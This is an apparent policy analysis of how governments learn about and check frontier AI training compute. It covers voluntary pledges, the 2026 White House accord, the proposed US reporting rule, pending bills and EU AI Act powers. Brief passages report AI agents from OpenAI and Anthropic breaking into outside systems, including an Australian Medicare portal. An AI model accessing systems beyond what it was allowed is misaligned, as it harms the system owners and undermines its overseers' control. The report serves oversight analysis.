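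Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as meeting them, suit the kind of company that signs, and allow the public to check compliance. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it did about each promise. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments beside its actions, but a company that keeps such a page is still assessing its own compliance.

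### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign it. The 2025 study covered five of the six companies, which averaged 71%, well above the average for all sixteen companies in the study.

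The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. These controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
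2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

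The outside auditor is the main advance on 2023, when the companies promised outside testing of their models but no audit of whether they kept their promises. But the accord leaves open who qualifies as independent, what the auditor should test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Mondaq notes that an auditor hired and paid by the company is in a different position from one appointed by a government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text sets no single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

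These gaps matter for compute. An auditor working inside a company could probably see its training logs, but none of the four layers requires the auditor to count the operations in those logs or compare the total with a figure the company gave to a regulator. An auditor who found an unreported run would report it to the board.

It's too early to tell whether the companies have kept the accord. Administration officials and the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. A committee that meets early could do so before the standards are due.

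The administration has meanwhile set up a task force on AI policy. As Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", so the task force may yet address checking. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines.

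### A late disclosure and a withdrawn pledge

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event and between ten and forty days after finding out.

The delay had two parts, which need different remedies. From June to August OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, so even an honest company would have had nothing to report. The same is true of a developer that miscounts its compute in good faith. A penalty for late reports does little to help a company discover what it doesn't know. Better monitoring would help, and the first layer of the accord, signed 19 days after the disclosure, calls for it.

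OpenAI knew from August onwards. A company needs time to establish what happened before it can describe it, but without a fixed deadline the company also decides how much time is enough. A law could set that deadline, but the accord doesn't, and none of its four layers requires a company to tell the owner of a computer system that one of the company's models has broken into it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition makes sense if a company that pauses alone lets others overtake it, perhaps ones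 that take less care.

That argument is reasonable, but it supports much of what critics say about voluntary pledges. A promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, which is when a competitor is close behind. The new condition is also much harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether a company has announced a pause, but whether it has a significant lead depends on unreleased models at several companies, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

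Unlike the events in Australia, Anthropic's change was public, and anyone could compare the two versions of the policy. Anthropic could make the change on its own because the promise was voluntary, whereas a company would have to persuade a legislature to remove a statutory duty.

### Are voluntary promises worth having?

One argument for voluntary commitments is that they can be made quickly. The 2023 accord needed one meeting at the White House. The companies meant their commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues, and three years later no comparable federal statute is in force. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal and apply one approach across several countries. A company facing legal penalties may instead concentrate on reducing its legal risk.

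Supporters of voluntary agreements can also point to the access they give governments to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to open their models to the US AI Safety Institute, and Britain's testing of models before release also rests on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the American government to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such access achieves more than most reporting laws would, since a government learns far more about a model by examining it than by receiving a compute figure.

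The Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, and the vice president defended this position on the day of the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Some outside experts see merit in this approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

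Critics object that the companies set the terms. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said the accord lets them "define what counts as safety" (quoted in MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Outsiders also may not know the terms of voluntary access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August 2026 White House meeting that was meant to end confusion over the rules for frontier models. The large companies attended, and smaller ones were unhappy that the rulebook was private. Outsiders who haven't read the rules can't check whether a company is following them.

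Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. This could do harm if legislators decide that a law is unnecessary because the companies have already agreed to behave. On legislation, the accord says only that it may make sense to put its steps into law "over time".

Companies that cooperate without a law behind them may also face legal trouble. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet and set standards together, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. If a government set the standards, the companies would avoid much of this risk.

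The strongest objection to a voluntary arrangement for compute reporting is that it covers only the companies that join. The companies with the best scores in 2025 had mostly signed first, and most of the accord's signatories were already among the better performers. A developer like Birch, which files no report, has no reason to sign anything. If it did sign the accord, it could choose its own auditor and keep the findings private.

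The voluntary commitments companies made in 2023 outlasted Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty, but they gained no new means of enforcement.

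## What became of the United States' federal reporting rule?

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. In that time the Commerce Department sent AI companies one compulsory survey and proposed a rule requiring them to report every quarter. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. But the department had written out its procedure in detail and had wide inspection powers under a much older law, so the proposal shows fairly precisely what a federal compute report would have involved and where the checking was missing.

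### What the order asked for

In section 4.2 of the order, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information about models and computing clusters. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intending to, had to describe their training plans, name who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training process and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

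A dual-use foundation model was, roughly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon, or could easily be made good at them. The order also set the numerical thresholds, which Commerce could update.

The order's legal force came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allowed the president to gather information from companies to judge whether American industry could support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected this information through compulsory surveys. It sent one to AI companies on 26 January 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. The survey went to companies that officials had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind, so a company they did not know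 about would not have received it.

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) briefly described the survey results that October. It said developers had notified the department of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large clusters capable of such training. It didn't name the companies, give any compute figures, or mention checking the answers. The survey therefore shows that the government could get replies from companies it already knew about, but it is much weaker evidence that those replies were accurate.

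### From one survey to a quarterly duty

The bureau published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the earlier questionnaire a "pilot survey". The main change was that each company would have had to work out for itself whether it was covered and, if so, write to the bureau, whereas officials had chosen whom to survey in January.

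The reporting duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. The definition of who would have to report did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company that understates its compute, had decided in March to start a run above 10^26 operations in August. It would have had to email the bureau by 15 April, because the notice due then covered everything planned up to 15 October. The bureau would have replied with questions, and Alder would have had 30 days to answer them. Each time its answers were incomplete, it would have had 14 more days to complete them. It would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification, but could have asked for longer. The bureau could well have had full answers before the run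 began.

The timetable worked less well when a company decided to train a model shortly before starting. The other deadlines fell in the middle of July, October and January. A company that decided in May to begin a 60-day training run on 1 June would not have had to tell the bureau until 15 July, when the run would have been almost three-quarters finished.

Once a company had reported something, it would have had to send an email in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to affirm that it had nothing to report. After seven such affirmations in a row, it could have stopped until it had a new run or cluster.

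The affirmation was narrower than AGORA's summary suggests. The rule's operative text required it only from those who had already filed a notice, so it would have helped the bureau keep track of companies that had come forward once. Birch, the hypothetical company that never files, would not have had to send an affirmation and so would not have had to make a false statement. The rule's introduction did describe the affirmation more broadly, as a quarterly duty for covered persons with nothing to report, which read literally would have included every American citizen.

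### Who would have crossed the thresholds?

The bureau counted operations toward the model threshold of 10^26 the same way the usual formula for training compute does. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The definition of training covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as pre-training. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the rule did not specify whether to add together several runs on the same model. A developer that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run was reportable. Under a cumulative count like the European one, the model's total would have been 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold.

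The cluster threshold left a larger gap. It was set at a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, but the bureau didn't specify a number format. A cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to pass that speed with 16-bit numbers, or about 51,000 with 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would have fallen below the threshold in either format, even though, under Clark's assumptions, it could complete a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the model threshold, in about 87 days. Birch could therefore have trained a model of that size without owning a reportable cluster.

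The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. It noted that 10^26 operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had needed. It expected the number of companies to grow, although it could raise the thresholds to limit that growth. It estimated the total work for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or around two working weeks per quarter for one employee.

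### Where the checking was missing

The proposed section listed the topics on which the bureau had to ask questions: training activities and their security, ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other information about safety or national security. The list omitted the amount of compute used for training, the figure on which the reporting duty depended. It also omitted the location and power of clusters, although the order required companies to report cluster location and power. The bureau could ask about other topics, and probably would have, but the text didn't require it to.

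If the bureau had asked Alder for its training compute, Alder could have given its false figure. The procedure had no step for comparing that answer with the data centre's invoices. The bureau could return incomplete filings, but Alder's would have been complete but false. The proposed section also included no method for finding companies, such as Birch, that had not written in.

### The powers in the Defense Production Act

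The bureau had legal authority to check reports. The Act, as quoted in the Federal Register, allowed the president to require reports and record-keeping, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The president had delegated these powers to Commerce, which had passed them to the bureau.

The powers also covered "any person", which included the operator of a data centre as well as the developer renting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have asked Alder's operator for its invoices. To find Birch, it could have surveyed every large operator about its biggest customers. An operator couldn't have refused by citing a confidentiality agreement with a customer, because under Part 702, the bureau's existing survey regulations, the duty to answer overrides private agreements. The bureau had to show that each survey served the purposes of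 the Act and didn't duplicate adequate data it already had, but neither condition would have been hard to meet here.

The penalties were much weaker than the powers of inspection. If a company failed to answer a survey, the bureau could issue a subpoena, and the government could ask a federal court to enforce it. A person who wilfully failed to answer faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is about 0.01% of Clark's figure of $104 million for a training run at the American threshold, and one hundredth of New York's maximum for a first violation. A prison sentence might worry an executive more, but prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was wilful.

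In a typical survey, a company official also certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. This makes a named person answerable for the figure, but it helps little if colleagues gave that person the wrong number.

The existing penalties were also a poor fit for the new duty. Part 702 penalises failure to comply with its section 702.4, which applies to a person who "receives a survey or other request for information". Birch would have received neither, and its offence would have been failing to send the first email required by the new section 702.7, which the bureau did not propose to add to the penalty clause. The government might have been able to rely on the Act's own penalty provision, on which the fine in Part 702 is based. But the proposed rule left the consequences of failing to report less clear than those of ignoring a survey.

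### Was a defence law the right tool?

In the proposed rule, the bureau answered at length the possible objection that the safety of a commercial chatbot has little to do with the Act's purpose, which is to make sure the country can produce what its armed forces need. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most advanced models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know how many American companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use.

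This is a good argument for asking who is training large models and on what hardware, but a weaker one for some of the other questions. The bureau justified asking about dangerous capabilities partly on the grounds that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use the models. The same reasoning would justify asking for almost any information about a powerful technology. However, the Act expressly allowed the government to study industry's capabilities, and the proposal would only have let the bureau collect information from companies, not stop a training run or block a release.

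Even if the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours was several times too low, complying would have cost companies very little compared with a frontier training run, and the bureau described all the affected companies as well resourced. Part of the burden was harder to measure in hours, because companies could not know in advance what the bureau would ask and had only 30 days to answer.

Keeping the reports secret was a harder problem. They would have brought together the locations of the country's largest clusters and descriptions of how each company guarded its model weights, which could have helped a foreign intelligence service choose targets. The bureau acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The law barred officials from disclosing survey answers unless keeping them secret would harm national defence. Anyone who wilfully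 broke this rule faced the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refused to answer.

That safeguard deals with leaks by officials but not with theft by hackers. It would also have made enforcement harder. Researchers who estimate training compute from public information could not have compared their estimates with the filed figures, and employees could have noticed that their company's report was wrong only if they had seen it inside the company. The bureau would therefore have had to do all the checking itself.

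### What the revocation ended

Commerce only proposed the rule, so companies were never required to report quarterly. Trump's revocation of the order removed the instruction that had led Commerce to write the rule. It isn't clear whether the bureau formally withdrew the proposal, or what happened to the survey and the answers it had already collected. The order had also led to a separate proposal to require cloud firms to identify their foreign customers.

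The bureau's general power to survey industry under Part 702 comes from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order, not from Biden's order. As long as those remain in force, a future administration could send AI companies another survey without waiting for Congress. It could ask for compute figures and demand the operators' records at the same time, which the 2024 procedure did not provide for.

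### Federal duties and bills in late 2026

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal compute reporting duty in force. The September accord is voluntary, and so are the pre-release reviews under Executive Order 14409, as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Mark Warner's office, 2026) confirms.

Several bills would create binding duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, this official would receive registrations and incident reports, and would license independent organisations to verify what developers do. These verifiers are the main improvement on the 2024 proposal, which gave nobody the task of testing reports. The under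 secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing and overseeing them. How much the verifiers could find out about training compute may depend on those rules.

According to Trahan's office, the bill would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A weak federal scheme could therefore leave developers facing less checking than they do now. In September the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

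Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and technical details for running them at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

Tying the reporting duty to a model's release makes missing reports much easier to notice, because launches are public and officials could compare them with the register. With the weights, the NSA could also count a model's parameters (P) itself, but it would still have to trust the developer for the number of training tokens (D), the other number in the formula 6 × P × D. As PolicyRisk describes it, the duty would not cover a model that a company trained and kept for its own use.

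Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, defines its scope by training compute. The Department of Energy would run a compulsory programme to test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, and companies that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. At that rate, the fines would exceed the $104 million cost of a training run at the American threshold after about fifteen weeks. Fines this large would matter to a large developer, but the department would still have to discover that an untested system existed.

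Two more Senate bills appeared before the November 2026 elections. Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, all Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It is unconfirmed whether the bill contains a compute reporting duty. Schatz also joined Chris Coons and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, on a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). Using an existing agency would avoid the delay of building a new one.

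Senate leaders were meanwhile discussing a measure closer to real inspection. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that in September the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Such tests show what a model can do, but auditors would need separate access to training logs to check its compute. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a non-binding framework for legislation that would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, according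 to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

The elections improved the prospects for a federal law without making one likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Cruz has said he hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). But bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

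Trump remains the main obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that he said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, and that he has resisted measures that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

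## How does the European Union find out who has crossed its threshold?

The European Commission's AI Office learns that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP mainly from the developer, and the law doesn't provide for a routine check of the compute figure. Unlike the United States, though, the European Union has a reporting duty in force and an authority with the power to investigate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. The AI Office does the day-to-day work. The first round of formal questions seems to have been about something other than compute.

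### What a developer has to tell the Commission

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this standard. The developer, rather than the Commission, then has the burden of proof on whether the model is risky.

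The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026. Developers usually know before the model meets the condition, because they have to plan a training run this large. A company that decided in early May to start training on 1 June would have to notify the Commission before the end of May. Under the American draft rule of 2024, it could have waited until the middle of July.

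The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition, but the article doesn't mention logs or invoices. The developer also chooses how to count compute, and the Commission accepts estimates that may be off by as much as 30%.

It isn't entirely clear which developers have to notify the European Commission. The duty depends on the condition in Article 51, which is about capabilities, and the Commission's summary of Article 52 mentions capabilities as well as compute. On that reading, a developer that trained an exceptionally capable model with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, would also have to notify. But the Commission's FAQ describes the notice only for models that meet the compute threshold, and a developer below it could reasonably rely on that.

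A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, for instance because it performs much worse than the leading models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the developer hears of the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

Companies do not have to notify the Commission about some models above the threshold, or do not have to yet. The Act covers only models placed on the EU market, so it excludes models sold only elsewhere and some that companies keep for themselves. However, the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that modifies someone else's model normally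 becomes its provider, the party with the legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. It could add 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties.

Tying the duty to the market makes the search easier, because the AI Office can start from the models on sale in Europe. American officials looking for Birch, the hypothetical company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and tells nobody, would have had to start from data centres. Once Birch offers its model to European customers, the AI Office knows whom to ask about it, but not yet how much compute the model took.

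### Which powers could expose a missing or false report?

A false figure is often harmless to the European scheme. Alder, the company that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and reported 1.2 × 10^26, would gain nothing by this lie in the EU, because both figures are far above the threshold of 10^25 and the duties don't increase with compute. Only developers slightly over the threshold have a reason to lie. A developer that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and records 0.9 × 10^25 files no notice, and its false figure stays in its own records until an official asks for it.

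| Power | Could it expose a missing report? | Could it expose a false one? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and rebuttal (Article 52) | No | Only if the developer's own evidence is inconsistent |
| Designation by the Commission (Article 52) | No, but it can bring a model that went unreported under the rules | No |
| Published list of models (Article 52) | Yes, if outsiders compare it with the models on sale | No |
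| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Yes | Only indirectly, by prompting an investigation |
| Information request (Article 91) | Yes, if officials ask the right company | Yes, if they ask for the underlying records |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Possibly, if the model is better than its stated compute suggests | Partly |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | No | No |
| Fines (Article 101) | No | No |

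The Commission can avoid the problem of counting compute through **designation**. According to an older set of answers from the European Commission, it can classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, using criteria that include the model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools. Officials can judge much of this from outside the company. If Birch's model performed as well as the best, the Commission could designate it without learning the compute figure. Birch could ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

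Fining Birch for the missing notice would be harder. The Commission would have to show that the model met the condition and that Birch failed to notify it in time, and Birch would hold much of the evidence. Designation also depends on the Commission choosing to act.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Researchers such as Epoch AI could compare the list with their own compute estimates and point out any missing models. However, the article sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. Without it, outsiders can't tell which developers have notified the Commission.

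**The scientific panel** consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to Article 90, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions in Article 51. The second ground covers a model that meets those conditions but that its developer failed to report. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer.

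The panel can't demand records itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Until the Commission does, the panel may have to estimate training compute from public evidence, such as a model's performance and its developer's chip purchases. Such estimates would be accurate enough to show that Birch's model, at thirty times the threshold, had crossed it, but they would be of little use for a model just above it, at 1.1 × 10^25.

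**Information requests** are the European Commission's best tool for checking compute. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, which covers computational resources, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The provider must answer and remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

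The AI Office can ask any provider on the market how much compute it has used, including one that has never come forward. If it asked Birch, Birch would have to give the true figure or lie, and lying would be a separate offence.

It can't use Article 91 to question the data centre, though, because the article covers only the provider of the model. Officials could ask Birch for its copies of the operator's invoices, but they would be relying on Birch to hand over genuine ones.

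Developers who release a model under a free and open licence don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that believes or claims its model is below the threshold may therefore have no official compute record to hand over.

**Evaluations** give officials access to the model itself. Article 92 (ai-act-law.eu) allows evaluations to assess compliance, if information requests haven't produced enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how much access officials can demand. They can ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can order the developer to switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests. They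 can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts those experts had with AI companies in at least the previous twelve months.

These powers are strong for finding out what a model can do, but less suited to finding out how much compute went into it, because the regulation doesn't mention the training cluster or its logs. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes the logs, and a developer could reply that the access is to the model. The new Article 75a does let the AI Office inspect premises and interview people, as Mondaq explains, but these powers cover AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model, and not the duties on the model itself.

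The Commission can impose corrective measures and fines only after it has found a problem. It can require a developer to reduce a model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Even €15 million is more than Clark's estimate of the computing cost of a training run at the European threshold. For a company the size of Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

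Fines must be proportionate, so a late notice alone would not lead to a fine close to these sums. The Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A careless miscount could count as negligence, but a developer whose reasonable estimate fell just below the threshold would have a good defence.

A company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach, that period starts when the breach ends. Failing to file a notice is arguably a breach that continues until the company files it, in which case Birch couldn't avoid a fine just by waiting five years.

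### What does signing the Code of Practice change?

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the Code can demonstrate compliance by following it, while one that doesn't sign must explain why its own methods are good enough, and the Commission assesses the explanation. For the first year, the AI Office also promised to treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, but the Commission must still take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

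The duty to notify comes from the Act itself, so it applies whether or not a developer signs the code of practice. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed at all. Meta therefore has to justify its approach to every duty, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. The transparency duties include documenting training compute.

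The AI Office probably learns more from companies that talk to it regularly. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025, and says that most of the relevant ones have signed the Code. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that, according to an AI Office official, larger developers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The larger developers were reluctant to share even the training data summaries that the law already required, and the Commission couldn't yet compel them.

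### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month, probably on Monday 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It fits what Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv: the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

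The document's title, "Simple request for information", is misleading. Under the rules for AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. But under Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including some from China, received requests. The Commission hasn't published their names. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of questions. One covered security, testing by outsiders, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published the required summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in this second group alone.

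The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies about safety, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying a Euronews report. Over the summer, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, which it judged insufficient.

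Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act's duties are tied to models on the EU market. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the duties begin only when a model reaches the market, the AI Office also has a weaker claim to information about a training run still under way, even though Article 52 requires notice of it.

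No public account mentions the AI Office asking about training compute or a missing notification. Mätzler's comes closest, saying that the AI Office expected developers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk also received extra questions about their safety duties. But the AI Office must already have known or assumed which models were in that category to send those questions, so they did not help it find any it had missed.

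The full text of the requests isn't public, so they may include a question about compute. If they don't, the AI Office missed an easy opportunity. It was already writing to more than 30 companies that had stayed out of its dialogues, and it could have added a line asking each for its largest model's training compute.

Arab 48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026, in Arabic) that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October. It notes that a request doesn't mean the Commission has established a breach. The Commission appears to have issued no finding or fine by early December.

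### Who can tip off the AI Office?

The AI Office opened three channels for outsiders when enforcement began, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes how each one works.

The whistleblower tool is the only one well suited to compute. It is for people with a professional connection to a developer, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report anonymously in any EU language, and officials can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. An engineer at Birch could reveal that the company had never notified the Commission, and one at Alder could say which figure was false. A technician employed by the data centre's operator may have seen the cluster running for two months, but it isn't clear whether that counts as a professional connection to the developer.

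Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, can complain through a separate channel. They have to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint. The channel covers Articles 53 to 55, on documentation, copyright and safety, but not the duty to notify in Article 52. A downstream company is also unlikely to know the compute figure, since it sees only the model's answers and the documentation that the developer chooses to provide. It could still raise the matter indirectly, by complaining that the developer of a very capable model hasn't carried out the safety duties that apply above the threshold. Officials would have to find out whether the model was above the threshold before they could reject this complaint.

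The general complaints tool is open to any individual or organisation, but it excludes complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55 and doesn't allow anonymous complaints. A researcher who worked out from public data that a model had probably crossed 10^25 FLOP would have no dedicated form for reporting it, but could publish the estimate and hope that the scientific panel noticed.

### Staff and technical capacity

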